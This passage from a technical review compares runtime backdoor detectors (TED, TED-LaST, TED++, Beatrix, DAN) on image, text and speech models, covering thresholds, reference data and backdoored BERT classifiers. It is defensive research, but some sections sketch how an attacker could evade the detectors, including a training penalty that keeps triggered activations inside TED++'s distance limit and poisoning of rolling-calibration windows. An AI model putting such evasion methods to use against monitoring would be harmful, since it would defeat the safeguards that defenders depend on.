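TED-LaST avoids this by fitting a separate detector to the clean rank vectors of each class. When the model predicts "speed limit", TED-LaST checks the input only with the detector for speed-limit signs. Beatrix does the same with its Gram features.

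The disadvantage is that each detector has less data. With 20 clean images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each class model has only 20 rank vectors, compared with 200 for a pooled model. In a network with 17 layers, 20 vectors are just enough to estimate an invertible covariance matrix, but the estimate will be poor. With ten images per class, the vectors vary in at most nine directions, so the defender has to simplify the model or use shrinkage, as with the Mahalanobis distance.

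### Weighting layers by modularity

A high rank is stronger evidence of a trigger in some layers than in others. It is weak evidence in a layer that mixes speed-limit signs with warning signs, for example. TED-LaST therefore weights the layers using modularity, a measure from network science of how strongly a graph divides into groups.

To apply it to a layer, we can treat each clean image as a point, link images whose activations are close together, and use the classes as groups. In its standard form, modularity is

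Q = Σ_c [L_c/E − (D_c/2E)²]

Here E is the total number of links, L_c is the number of links between two images of class c, and D_c is the number of link ends at images of class c. The first term is the share of links that fall within the class. The second is the expected share if the links joined images at random but every image kept its number of links.

If eight links join three speed-limit signs and three warning signs, and each class holds half of the link ends, random linking would put half of the links within classes. If six of the eight links in one layer join images of the same class, Q = 6/8 − 1/2 = 0.25. If only four do in another layer, Q = 0, and the links carry no information about class. A high rank is more surprising in the layer with Q = 0.25, so it makes sense to give that layer more weight.

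The subtraction is important when classes are unequal in size. If 90% of the reference images were speed-limit signs, most links would join two speed-limit signs even in a layer whose activations were unrelated to class. About 82% of the links in that layer would fall within a class, but modularity would still be close to zero.

Modularity weights will tend to favour later layers, where classes are usually better separated. This is a drawback for detecting triggered inputs, because these inputs have their most unusual ranks in early layers and often look normal by the last one. The most useful layers are probably in the middle, where the clean classes have separated but triggered inputs are still close to their original class.

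TED already adjusts for some of this, because its outlier model gives less weight to layers where clean ranks vary a lot. A layer's rank variance and its modularity will often be correlated, so the benefits of using each may partly overlap.

### Cumulative rank change

TED-LaST also measures how far the rank moves in total as the input passes through the layers:

C = Σ |K_{ℓ+1} − K_ℓ|

The clean speed-limit sign in the earlier example had ranks 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, so its cumulative rank change is 2. The triggered stop sign had ranks 40, 35, 22, 2, 1. Its changes are 5, 13, 20 and 1, which add up to 39.

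If the rank never rises, the total is the first rank minus the last. The vectors 40, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 40, 30, 20, 10, 1 both give 39, although the first input changes neighbourhood in one step and the second changes gradually. An attacker therefore can't lower this measure by spreading the trigger's effect over more layers. To lower it, they have to make the input look more like the target class from the start, for example by choosing a target class that already resembles the original one.

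Clean inputs can also have a large cumulative change if their ranks fluctuate. For example, the ranks 20, 3, 15, 2, 1 give 17 + 12 + 13 + 1 = 43, which is more than the triggered stop sign's total. This could happen to an unusual picture in layers that mix the classes. Class-specific detectors and layer weights should both help, because they account for how much the ranks of ordinary clean images fluctuate.

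### Results for TED-LaST

The main tests used Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the attacks Qi and colleagues designed to defeat training-set filters. These are the F1 scores on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 79.3% | 92.9% |

The size of the improvement is hard to judge from F1 scores. Suppose half of the inputs carried triggers and both detectors flagged 5% of clean inputs. TED would then have caught about 56% of Adap-Blend inputs and 69% of Adap-Patch inputs, while TED-LaST would have caught about 93% and 91%. Flagging every input in this test would give an F1 of 66.7%, so TED's 69.4% on Adap-Blend is a poor result.

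The TED-LaST paper also introduces a stronger version of these attacks, with several target classes, and reports that the method still detects it. The experiments used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with residual networks of 20 and 101 layers.

TED-LaST's design suits attacks with several targets. It compares each input only with clean images, unlike SCAn and Beatrix's offline test, so its reference data stay the same no matter how many classes the attacker targets.

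### A good rank with a distant neighbour

Suppose that in some layer, a triggered input is at a distance of 50 from the nearest speed-limit sign and 51 from the nearest image of any other class. The input gets rank 1, the best possible. But if clean speed-limit signs usually lie within 5 of one another in that layer, the input is much farther from them than a clean sign would be. TED-LaST's separate models for each class don't solve this problem, because TED-LaST also relies on ranks.

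This is more likely in layers with many activations. If an input moves 100 units in a direction in which clean images don't vary, an image that was 1 unit away from it is now 100.005 units away, and one that was 5 units away is now 100.125 units away. Their order is unchanged, but the distances are almost equal, so a small further change in the activations can reorder the neighbours.

A small reference set worsens the problem because few images can rank between a normal position and a suspicious one. With five images from each of ten classes, the first image of the predicted class would have an average rank of only 8.5 even if the images were sorted at random.

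*TED++* illustrates the problem with two-dimensional plots of four layers of a CIFAR-10 network with a Trojan backdoor. In the first layer shown, triggered and clean inputs lie together. The triggered inputs then begin to separate from the clean ones, and in the third plot most of them lie outside the region of clean activations but still get the best rank. In the last plot, the two groups lie together again. The plots use UMAP, which can distort distances when it compresses thousands of activations into two dimensions, so the detection results are stronger evidence.

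### The distance limit in TED++

TED++ assumes that the clean activations of each class lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer's activation space. It surrounds this surface with a tube and treats any activation outside the tube as suspicious. A few clean reference images are not enough to determine the surface, so in practice the tube consists of balls around their activations.

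For each layer, the detector does the following:

1. It finds the reference image v* of the predicted class that is closest to the input.
2. It estimates a radius τ from the distances between clean reference images.
3. If the input is farther than τ from v*, it sets the rank to the total number of reference images.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the rank that TED would give.

With 43 traffic-sign classes and five images per class, there are 215 reference images. The highest rank TED could give is 211, when all 210 images from other classes are closer to the input than any image from the predicted class. TED++ gives an input outside the tube rank 215, so it treats being too far from the predicted class as worse than being closer to every image from the other classes.

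*TED++* describes the radius in three ways that don't agree:

- In the equation, the detector selects the half of each class's reference images that are closest to the input. The radius is the largest distance between any two selected images of the same class, with the maximum taken over all classes.
- In the listing of the algorithm, the detector calculates one radius per layer before any input arrives.
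- In the discussion of the settings, the limit is the distance from v* to the farthest of its own nearest neighbours, again counting half of the class.

The equation can't have produced the published results. With two images per class, half of each class is a single image, and its distance to itself is 0. Almost every input would then fall outside the tube in every layer and get the same rank vector, so the detector would do no better than chance. Yet the paper reports a mean AUROC of 0.946 on CIFAR-10 with two images per class. The version based on the neighbours of v* doesn't have this problem.

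The choice also affects which triggers the detector can find. Suppose v* is a speed-limit sign whose three nearest neighbours among the other speed-limit signs are at distances 3, 4 and 6. The radius is then 6, so a triggered input at distance 9 falls outside it. If the radius is instead the maximum over all classes, and some warning signs are 12 apart, the same input falls inside. The most varied class would set the limit for every other class, which is similar to the fault that TED-LaST corrects.

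The defender chooses β, the fraction of each class that the radius uses. In tests with the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, values between 0.5 and 0.9 gave the best results. A larger β lets a single unusual clean image widen the tube, while a smaller one makes the tube so narrow that clean inputs fall outside. The main experiments used 0.5. A defender can't repeat this tuning without triggered inputs, but the wide range of workable values suggests that β doesn't need to be exact.

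### Scoring by reconstruction error

TED++ combines the adjusted ranks into a vector R, as TED does, and fits a principal component analysis to the vectors of the clean images. It then scores a new input by how badly the main directions of clean variation reproduce its vector:

R̂ = UUᵀR and e = ‖R − R̂‖²

The columns of U are the directions the detector keeps. If clean rank vectors vary only along these directions, their reconstruction error e is small. The detector flags an input if its e exceeds a threshold set from the clean images.

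Suppose a triggered input has the ranks 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 under TED, the same as a clean speed-limit sign. TED can't distinguish the two, and their cumulative rank changes are also the same. But if the triggered input lies far outside the tube in layers 2 to 4, TED++ changes its ranks to 3, 215, 215, 215, 1.

In a simple case, the detector keeps only the direction along which all five ranks are equal, so reconstruction replaces each rank with their average. The average is 1.4 for the clean sign and 129.8 for the triggered input, and the reconstruction errors are 3.2 and about 54,000.

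Reconstruction error does not measure how far a vector lies along the directions kept in the reconstruction. In this example, an input outside the tube in all five layers would have the vector 215, 215, 215, 215, 215 and an error of 0. The outlier score described earlier for TED would flag this input because it also includes unusual values along the main directions. The attacks plotted in *TED++* leave the tube only in some layers, so this problem does not affect them, but a defender could address it by also checking for inputs with high ranks in every layer.

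TED++ still fits one model to the rank vectors of all classes, so each of the two follow-ups corrects only one of the two faults. Combining them would be difficult with five images per class, because each class's model would be fitted to only five rank vectors.

### Results for TED++

*TED++* compares the two detectors on nine attacks, using an 18-layer ResNet and five clean images per class. The table lists AUROCs for both detectors and for IBD-PSC, a runtime detector that amplifies the model's activations at several layers and checks how the prediction changes.

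| Attack | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | IBD-PSC, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB | IBD-PSC, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.964 |
| Blend | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.864 | 0.996 | 0.886 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.623 | 0.931 | 0.859 | 0.740 | 0.969 | 0.864 |
| WaNet | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.974 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.886 |
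| Trojan | 0.629 | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.891 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| Dynamic triggers | 0.815 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.976 | 0.963 |
| TaCT | 0.686 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.488 |
| SSDT | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.485 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.531 |
| Mean | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.957 | 0.837 |

TED++ has the highest mean on both datasets, mainly because it does not do very badly on any attack. On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC beats it on five of the nine attacks but does no better than chance against SSDT. TED beats TED++ on Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10, and on BadNets and SSDT on GTSRB.

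The distance limit may explain why TED++ sometimes does worse than TED. With five images per class, the estimated tube radius will sometimes be too small. A clean input just outside the tube then gets the worst possible rank, whereas TED would have given it a rank such as 1 and accepted it.

But small differences in the table may also be due to chance. The public code for *TED++* uses 50 test samples by default, and every AUROC for TED and TED++ on CIFAR-10 is a multiple of 1/2,500, which is what 50 triggered and 50 clean inputs would produce. With a test of this size, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference on WaNet is too small to be convincing, and it reverses with ten images per class, where TED falls to 0.756. The differences on Adap-Blend, Trojan and TaCT are far too large to be due to chance.

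TED's AUROC on Adap-Blend was still only 0.760 with 20 reference images per class, so the small reference set doesn't fully explain its poor result. This fits the low F1 score in the TED-LaST experiments.

The mean F1 scores in *TED++* are less reliable because they don't match the scores they are meant to average. The printed means for TED++ are 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on GTSRB, but the scores in those rows average 0.921 and 0.914. The means for TED are also too high, at 0.694 instead of 0.593 on CIFAR-10 and 0.816 instead of 0.788 on GTSRB. Overall, the errors understate TED++'s advantage over TED.

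We can work out the number of false alarms from the individual F1 scores, because nearly all of them match a test with 50 triggered and 50 clean inputs. On Adap-Blend, TED's F1 of 0.037 means it caught one triggered input and flagged three clean ones. TED++'s F1 of 0.891 means it caught 49 triggered inputs but also flagged 11 clean ones, a false positive rate of 22%.

The same calculation gives false positive rates of 6% to 18% for the other attacks on CIFAR-10, except WaNet, whose score doesn't fit this test size. So the thresholds for TED++ were too low for everyday use. Its high AUROCs suggest that higher thresholds would still catch many triggered inputs, but the paper doesn't report true positive rates at a fixed false positive rate.

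Detection was harder on TinyImageNet, which has small pictures from 200 classes. Across four attacks, mean AUROC was 0.892 for TED++, 0.821 for IBD-PSC and 0.693 for TED. IBD-PSC did better than TED++ on three of the four, and TED++ had its lowest AUROC, 0.792, on SSDT. The backdoored models classified only 56% to 59% of clean pictures correctly, so false alarms on misclassified clean pictures may account for part of the difficulty.

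TED did badly in this test even with 1,000 reference images, as many as in some of its original experiments. The number of images from the predicted class, only five here, may matter more than the total.

TED++ needs about as much computation per reference image as TED, so using five images per class reduces the total. It also reduces memory use. For PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, storing the activations of 50 reference images takes about 110 megabytes, a twentieth of what 1,000 images need. *TED++* acknowledges that the overhead can still become high for very deep networks.

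### Whether perfect inseparability is infeasible

*TED++* claims that creating an attack with perfectly inseparable activations "has proven infeasible" so far. It also argues that its success against Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch shows that Qi and colleagues' conclusion about latent separability is not entirely accurate.

The first claim describes the attacks that researchers have tried, and the paper doesn't prove that a better attack is impossible. The paper also assumes an attacker who can only poison the training data, although four of its nine attacks also use control over training. Someone who designs the network could add a block near the input that recognises the yellow square and replaces the picture's activations with those of a stored speed-limit sign. Every later layer would then compute exactly what it computes for the real sign. A defender might notice the extra block, but a detector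 that read only the later layers could not find the trigger.

To evade the detector, an attacker only needs to keep the ranks and distances it measures within the range of clean inputs, even if some other detector would still notice the trigger. Perfect inseparability is a stricter condition, and almost any visible trigger would probably fail it, because the first layers normally keep most of what is visible in the pixels.

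The second claim compares results from different tests, so both results can hold. Qi and colleagues' conclusion was about the last-layer activations of poisoned training samples, while TED++ uses many layers and checks inputs to the finished model, where the trigger can be stronger.

The results in *TED++* also show less separation between clean and triggered inputs than its discussion implies. The paper's claim of AUROCs above 0.95 in almost all cases holds for the tests with 20 images per class, but with five images per class, only 11 of the 22 combinations of attack and dataset exceed 0.95.

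### Attackers who optimise against the detector

Neither detector seems to have been tested against a model that an attacker trained to lower the detector's score. The strengthened attack in the TED-LaST experiments is harder to detect than the standard ones because of how it poisons the data. The attacks in the TED++ tests all come from earlier work, so none was designed with the distance limit in mind.

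An attacker who controls training could target that limit directly. If d_ℓ(x′) is the distance in layer ℓ from a triggered input to the nearest clean image of the target class, and τ_ℓ is the radius, they could add this penalty to the training objective:

Σ_ℓ max(0, d_ℓ(x′) − τ_ℓ)

The penalty is zero once the triggered input is inside the tube in every layer, so the attacker doesn't have to match the clean activations any more closely. The attacker doesn't know the defender's reference images but could estimate the radii from their own clean images. They would also have to keep the ordinary ranks low, which is probably hardest in the early layers, where a triggered stop sign still resembles other stop signs.

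It is unclear how much accuracy such a model would lose. A penalty on Gram features substantially weakened Beatrix on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy by about four points, but it applied only to the features used by one detector, which reads a single layer. Matching activations through the whole network could reduce accuracy more.

*DetectViT* (2026) includes a test of this kind for a different runtime detector, which looks for discrepancies between a vision transformer's attention heads, the components that determine how much each part of the picture influences the others. The attacker penalises the detector's two signals, separately or together, while training the backdoored model.

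A search found no independent tests of TED-LaST or TED++. The original TED did poorly against the quantization attack by Chen and colleagues. That attack would be a natural first test for TED-LaST, because a gradual shift between classes should raise the cumulative rank change as much as an abrupt one. The attack would be a harder test for TED++ if each layer moved the activations so little that they stayed inside the tube.

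## Clean reference data and the alarm threshold

TED++ scored most triggered inputs higher than clean ones with only five clean images per class, but its thresholds flagged up to 22% of clean inputs. Both results are possible because the detector uses clean images to learn what normal activations look like, while the defender uses their scores to set the alarm threshold. A few images per class can be enough to learn normal activations, but setting a threshold with a low false positive rate takes many more.

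### Calculating the threshold

The simplest rule raises an alarm only if an input scores higher than all n clean reference images. If the input is also clean and comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the highest score, so the expected false positive rate is 1/(n + 1). With 30 reference images the rate is 1/31, or 3.2%, and a rate of 1% requires 99. This formula holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as ties are rare.

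*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers the general method, which compares each new score with the n clean scores and calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new one)/(n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at or below the target rate. With 199 clean images and a target of 1%, it flags any input that scores higher than the second-highest-scoring clean image. With 30 images, p can't fall below 3.2%, so a detector with a target of 1% would never raise an alarm.

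These rates are averages over the reference sets a defender might have drawn. If the reference images happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and will cause excess false alarms for as long as the defender uses it. Under the highest-score rule, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ, because all n images would have to fall outside the highest-scoring share x of clean inputs.

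| Clean scores | Average false positive rate | Rate that one reference set in 20 will exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 45.1% |
| 8 | 11.1% | 31.2% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A defender who wants to be 95% sure that the false positive rate is below 1% needs 299 clean images instead of 99. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops guarantees of this stronger kind, including an upper limit on the false positive rate that holds for every threshold at once. These guarantees sometimes reduce the number of triggered inputs the detector catches.

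The clean scores also have to come from images that were not used to fit the detector. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Its detector monitors AI agents that operate phone apps, and it first computes a Mahalanobis distance on 2,048 activations. There were fewer clean screens than activations, so all the screens used to estimate the covariance had exactly the same distance. Similarly, with 30 images and 512 activations, a formula that ignores the directions with zero variance would give each of the 30 images a squared distance of 28.03, and the defender could not use those distances to estimate how new images would score.

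Kou and colleagues used separate parts of their clean data to fit the detector, set a loose first threshold and set the final threshold. They kept all screens from one app in the same part because screens from the same app may resemble one another, and splitting them up could make the held-out scores look too normal. Similarly, 30 video frames of one speed-limit sign would count as far fewer than 30 independent examples.

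Beatrix makes better use of a small reference set by repeatedly holding out a different part of it. TED-LaST and TED++ calculate their thresholds from the same images they use to fit the outlier model. This did little harm in *TED-LaST*, which reports using 200 images per class. The precision and F1 scores in its main tests imply false positive rates of 3.9% to 6.0%, close to the 5% target. With the 50 images TED++ had for CIFAR-10, the outlier model can fit the reference images much more closely than it fits new ones, which may explain why TED++ raised so many false alarms.

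### One threshold for all classes

With 30 images per class and a separate threshold for each class, the average false positive rate can't be lower than 3.2%. Pooling the scores of all 43 GTSRB classes gives 1,290 scores, more than enough for a target of 1%. But a pooled threshold controls only the overall rate, so individual classes can be far above or below it.

Suppose a model has ten equally common classes. A pooled threshold flags 1% of clean inputs in nine of them and 41% in the tenth, whose images vary more. The overall rate is 5%. If the tenth class later makes up half of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 21%, even though the rate within each class is the same. The threshold is also high for the other nine classes, so it lets more triggered inputs through there.

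The same thing happens with groups other than classes. The first step of Kou and colleagues' detector sends about 5% of clean screens to a second test because they look unusual. The second test flags 12.5% to 16.5% of those, or 0.6% to 0.8% of all clean screens, which is within the 1% target. But someone whose work always involved unusual screens would get a false alarm about once every six to eight steps.

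Pooling clean images across classes can also hurt the outlier model. In an ablation in *TED-LaST*, AUROC was highest when the outlier model learned only from clean images of the predicted class. Adding images from other classes lowered AUROC, and the first added class caused the largest drop.

A possible compromise is to keep the outlier models separate, rescale each class's scores by their own median and spread, and pool only the rescaled scores. Thirty images are enough to roughly estimate a class's median and spread, but too few to estimate its 99th percentile. The pooled threshold would then depend less on which classes vary most, but classes with unusually long tails would still get more false alarms.

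### How many clean images the detectors need

Beatrix used 30 clean images per class in its main experiments, a total of 300 for CIFAR-10 and 1,290 for GTSRB. Ma and colleagues found that its offline index could still identify the infected class with only eight per class. Eight are much less adequate for checking single inputs, because a separate threshold for each class, set from its eight images, would flag at least 11% of clean inputs on average.

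The figure of 200 images per class for TED-LaST may be too high. The paper says its setup matches the original TED experiments, but those used 200 images for all of CIFAR-10. If 200 per class is correct, a defender would need 8,600 trusted images for GTSRB, about 22% of its training set.

*TED++* has the most direct comparison of sample sizes. It tests TED and TED++ against the same nine attacks with between two and 20 images per class. These are the mean AUROCs:

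| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED's results fall most sharply when the number of reference images per class drops from five to two. With two per class, a new input can match either reference image of its predicted class, but a reference image can match only the other one, because TED doesn't compare an image with itself. If the 20 reference images for CIFAR-10 were ranked in random order, the closest match would have an average rank of 7 for a new input and 10 for a reference image. TED therefore learns to treat high ranks as normal, so the high ranks of triggered inputs stand out less.

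The scores for individual attacks are erratic. On CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC against TaCT was 0.743 with 20 images per class and 0.890 with two. Against Blend on GTSRB, it was 0.986 with 20 and 0.140 with two, which is far below chance and means that most triggered inputs looked more normal than clean ones. With so few reference images, the result must depend heavily on which images the defender has. The averages are more reliable, and TED++ does better on average at every reference set size.

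TED++'s mean of 0.946 with two images per class is impressive, but a defender also needs to set a threshold, and on CIFAR-10 would have only 20 clean scores to set it with. Even if all 20 came from images the detector had not learned from, the lowest possible average false positive rate would be 4.8%. A defender with so little data could use TED++ to choose which inputs to inspect first, but could not promise a low false positive rate.

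### Why TED's scores differ between papers

Both follow-up papers use TED as a baseline but report very different results for it on one of the attacks. The table shows the settings and F1 scores for CIFAR-10.

| | *TED-LaST* | *TED++* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20-layer ResNet | 18-layer ResNet |
| Clean images per class | 200 | 5 |
| Test inputs | 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean | Probably 50 triggered and 50 clean |
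| TED's F1 on Adap-Blend | 69.4% | 3.7% |
| TED's F1 on Adap-Patch | 79.3% | 81.0% |

The small reference set may explain the difference on Adap-Blend, although TED did well on Adap-Patch with the same five images per class. The two papers also used separately trained backdoored models, and a trigger can affect activations more strongly in one network than in another. F1 also depends on the threshold, which in *TED++* was so high that TED caught at most one Adap-Blend input.

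For the same reasons, we can't compare TED-LaST with TED++ from their published scores. A valid comparison would test both on the same backdoored models with the same reference images, and set each method's threshold to give the same false positive rate.

### Triggered images in the reference set

A defender may not notice that some of the trusted images carry a trigger, because even manual inspection can miss invisible triggers, as Ma and colleagues point out. When they mixed triggered images into the clean set, Beatrix still identified the infected class with up to five triggered images among the 30 per class. Sastry and Oore's earlier Gram detector was much less robust in the same comparison.

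Beatrix's advantage comes from using medians instead of the smallest and largest values. Suppose five of the 30 images are triggered and have lower values of some Gram entry than all 25 clean ones. The median moves from the 13th clean value to a point between the 10th and 11th. This shift is small compared with the normal range, which extends ten median absolute deviations on either side of the median.

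Medians no longer protect against contamination when most of the reference images are triggered. Five triggered images are a sixth of a set of 30 but more than half of a set of eight, so a defender who collects fewer clean images is also less protected.

The median and MAD can also fail when the clean data contains no triggered images. Suppose a Gram entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for 20 speed-limit signs photographed by day, and is about 5 for ten photographed at night. The median is at most 1.1 and the MAD at most 0.2, so the normal range ends no higher than 3.1. All ten night-time signs fall outside it, although they make up a third of the clean data.

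The threshold needs protection too, because it is a high percentile of the scores and triggered images tend to score highest. If a class's threshold is the highest of its 30 scores, and five of those scores come from triggered images, a new triggered input must score above all five to raise an alarm. By the same 1/(n + 1) rule, this happens at most one time in six on average, even if the median has kept the normal ranges intact.

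Pooling makes this less likely. With 300 scores on CIFAR-10, five of them from triggered images, a 5% target puts the threshold at the 15th-highest score, which would still belong to a clean image. A 1% target puts it at the third-highest, which would probably belong to a triggered one. Ma and colleagues measured the offline index for infected classes, so their test doesn't show how well the alarm threshold for single inputs tolerates contamination.

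This kind of failure is hard to notice because the detector seems to be working unusually well. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines why outliers in the reference set make the standard test conservative. When the outliers have high scores, they raise the threshold, so clean inputs set off fewer alarms than the target allows.

Methods based on nearest neighbours could be more vulnerable. If one stop sign with a yellow square gets into the reference set labelled as a speed-limit sign, other stop signs with the square may have it as their nearest neighbour in every layer. TED would then give them rank 1 throughout. The distance limit in TED++ might not help, because the new input would be close to the contaminated image. The experiments in *TED-LaST* and *TED++* don't test this.

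### Missing classes

A defender may have no clean images for some classes, and TED can't rank an input if the model predicts one of those classes. In that case, *TED++* replaces the prediction with the most probable class that the reference set contains, then checks the input against images of that class.

With 40% of classes missing and still five images for each remaining class, mean AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.957 to 0.869 on GTSRB. On TinyImageNet it rose from 0.810 to 0.875, which the paper attributes to having fewer classes, since this reduces noise in the ranks.

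The TinyImageNet baseline is lower than the mean of 0.892 in the paper's main results for the same four attacks, probably because the missing-class experiment used two images per class and the main one used five. Removing classes improved the result with two images per class, but it was still worse than with five images for every class.

These averages combine attacks whose target class is present with attacks whose target class is missing, and results for the two could differ greatly. Suppose the target class, "speed limit", is missing and a triggered stop sign arrives. If "stop" is the model's second choice, the detector compares the input with clean stop signs and may find nothing wrong. When a clean speed-limit sign arrives, the detector compares it with a class it doesn't belong to and may raise a false alarm. The safest option is to treat predictions of a missing class as unchecked,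 but if all classes are equally common, that leaves 40% of inputs without a check.

### When ordinary inputs change

The threshold calculation assumes that future clean inputs come from the same source as the reference images. For a traffic-sign camera, a change in the weather or a new lens breaks this assumption. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and fog raises them all by one standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false positives then flags 26% of clean signs, and one set for 1% flags 9%.

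The tests of Beatrix, TED-LaST and TED++ took reference images and clean test images from the same datasets, so they reveal little about clean inputs that differ from the reference data. Work on out-of-distribution detection gives some idea of the worst case. Sastry and Oore's Gram detector flagged nearly all the house-number images it was meant to find, but none of them had a trigger, so all those alarms would be false for a defender looking for backdoors. Smaller differences should cause fewer false alarms, since the detector was much worse at spotting images that resembled the training data.

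Kou and colleagues tested their phone agents under several harmless changes to the inputs. A detector that used only the Mahalanobis distance flagged between 0.7% and 1.1% of clean steps, close to its target of 1%. They acknowledge that their guarantee no longer holds once the data change, so the result is encouraging for the changes they tested but does not bound the false alarm rate under others.

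Larger changes can make a threshold useless even when the detector still ranks inputs well. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) studied language models in which a small draft model proposes words and the main model accepts or rejects them. Its detector looks for an unusual acceptance rate. The normal rate differed between chat, mathematics, programming and summarising, so a threshold set on one task was wrong for another, although clean and triggered inputs still differed. SpecGuard doesn't read activations, but an activation-based score could drift in the same way.

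To deal with this, Wen and colleagues propose rolling calibration, which keeps updating the normal range from recent traffic. This lets an attacker contaminate the reference data. If the defender sets a 1% threshold from the latest 1,000 inputs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and an attacker who gets ten high-scoring triggered inputs into that window can raise it to the level of those inputs' scores.

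Leaving out every flagged input would block this, but it would also remove the clean inputs with the highest scores. Each update would then lower the threshold, so more clean inputs would be flagged and removed before the next one. A defender could keep the threshold from falling by checking flagged inputs by hand and returning the clean ones to the reference data, if there are few enough alarms to check.

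## Text, speech, vision-language and generative models

Image classifiers suit these detectors because every image produces the same number of activations and the model chooses from a short list of classes, so the detector can compare an input with clean examples of the predicted class. Texts and recordings vary in length, so the defender must first convert their activations to a common size. Models that write text or operate a computer also have no short list of classes for this comparison.

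### Pooling over tokens

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a separate list of activations for each token. The base version of BERT has 768 activations per token in each layer, so a text of 20 tokens produces 15,360 numbers per layer, and one of 200 tokens produces 153,600. To compute an average or a covariance, the defender has to reduce these numbers to a list of fixed length, which is called pooling.

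A defender can average the activations over all tokens or read them at a single position, such as the one the model uses for its prediction. BERT classifiers predict the class from the activations of a special marker at the start of every text, while text generators predict the next token from the activations of the last token. A defender can also score every token separately and keep the highest score.

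Averaging token scores can hide a short trigger. Suppose token scores on clean text are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger word raises the score of one token by 5. In a text of 100 independent tokens, the average rises by only 0.05, while clean averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector based on the average catches about 13% of triggered texts, while one based on the highest score catches about 96%. But longer texts have more chances to contain a high score, so with a threshold set on texts of 100 tokens, the highest-score detector would flag about 40% of clean texts with 1,000 tokens.

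Each layer of BERT mixes information between token positions, so a trigger in the last sentence can still affect the [CLS] marker at the start of the text. The effect may take several layers to become visible there.

Gram matrices have a similar problem with length. Each entry is a sum of products over all positions, so a text twice as long has entries about twice as large. Unless the detector divides by the number of positions, a long clean text could fall outside the normal ranges.

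### Beatrix on text and speech

Beatrix's developers tested it on a BERT model that classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using two kinds of trigger. Homograph triggers replace a few characters with others that look the same. Beatrix caught 89.8% of comments with these triggers at a false positive rate of 5%. The other kind of trigger is an extra sentence that a language model writes to follow each comment. Beatrix caught 75.2% of comments with this trigger.

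They also tested a model that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. The trigger was a 0.05-second burst of noise. Beatrix caught 77.5% of triggered recordings at the same false positive rate, but its offline index still identified the target class.

These rates are well below most of Beatrix's results on images. A fluent sentence used as a trigger adds no foreign pattern, which may make it harder to detect, as with the warped and composite images that Beatrix sometimes missed. The speech trigger was a burst of noise, which is a foreign pattern, so the speech result must have another cause. The speech model was an LSTM, a network that processes a recording step by step, and its activations may not have the same relations between channels as those of an image network. The tests used only one dataset and one network for each type of data, so they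 can't separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

### Distances at every layer of a text classifier

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAN, a text detector that computes a Mahalanobis distance in every layer and uses the most abnormal one. DAN served as a baseline in the tests of TED on Twitter posts.

1. For each layer, DAN takes the activations of the marker at the start of the text.
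2. It computes class averages and a shared covariance from 80% of the clean texts.
3. It measures the squared distance of the other 20% from their nearest class average, and records the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of these distances in layer i.
4. For a new text x with squared distance Mᵢ(x) in layer i, the score is

   S(x) = maxᵢ (Mᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

The third step makes the layers comparable by measuring how many standard deviations each distance is from the clean mean. A distance 100 above the mean becomes 2 in a layer where clean distances have a standard deviation of 50, while a distance 40 above the mean becomes 8 in a layer where the standard deviation is 5.

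Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. These are the AUROCs of the distance in single layers:

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word as trigger | 0.545 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentence as trigger | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.999 | 0.752 |
| RIPPLES, designed to survive further training | 0.506 | 0.992 | 0.848 | 0.518 |
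| Layer-wise poisoning, which also trains the backdoor into early layers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.862 |
| Embedding poisoning, which changes only the numbers that represent the trigger word | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.786 |

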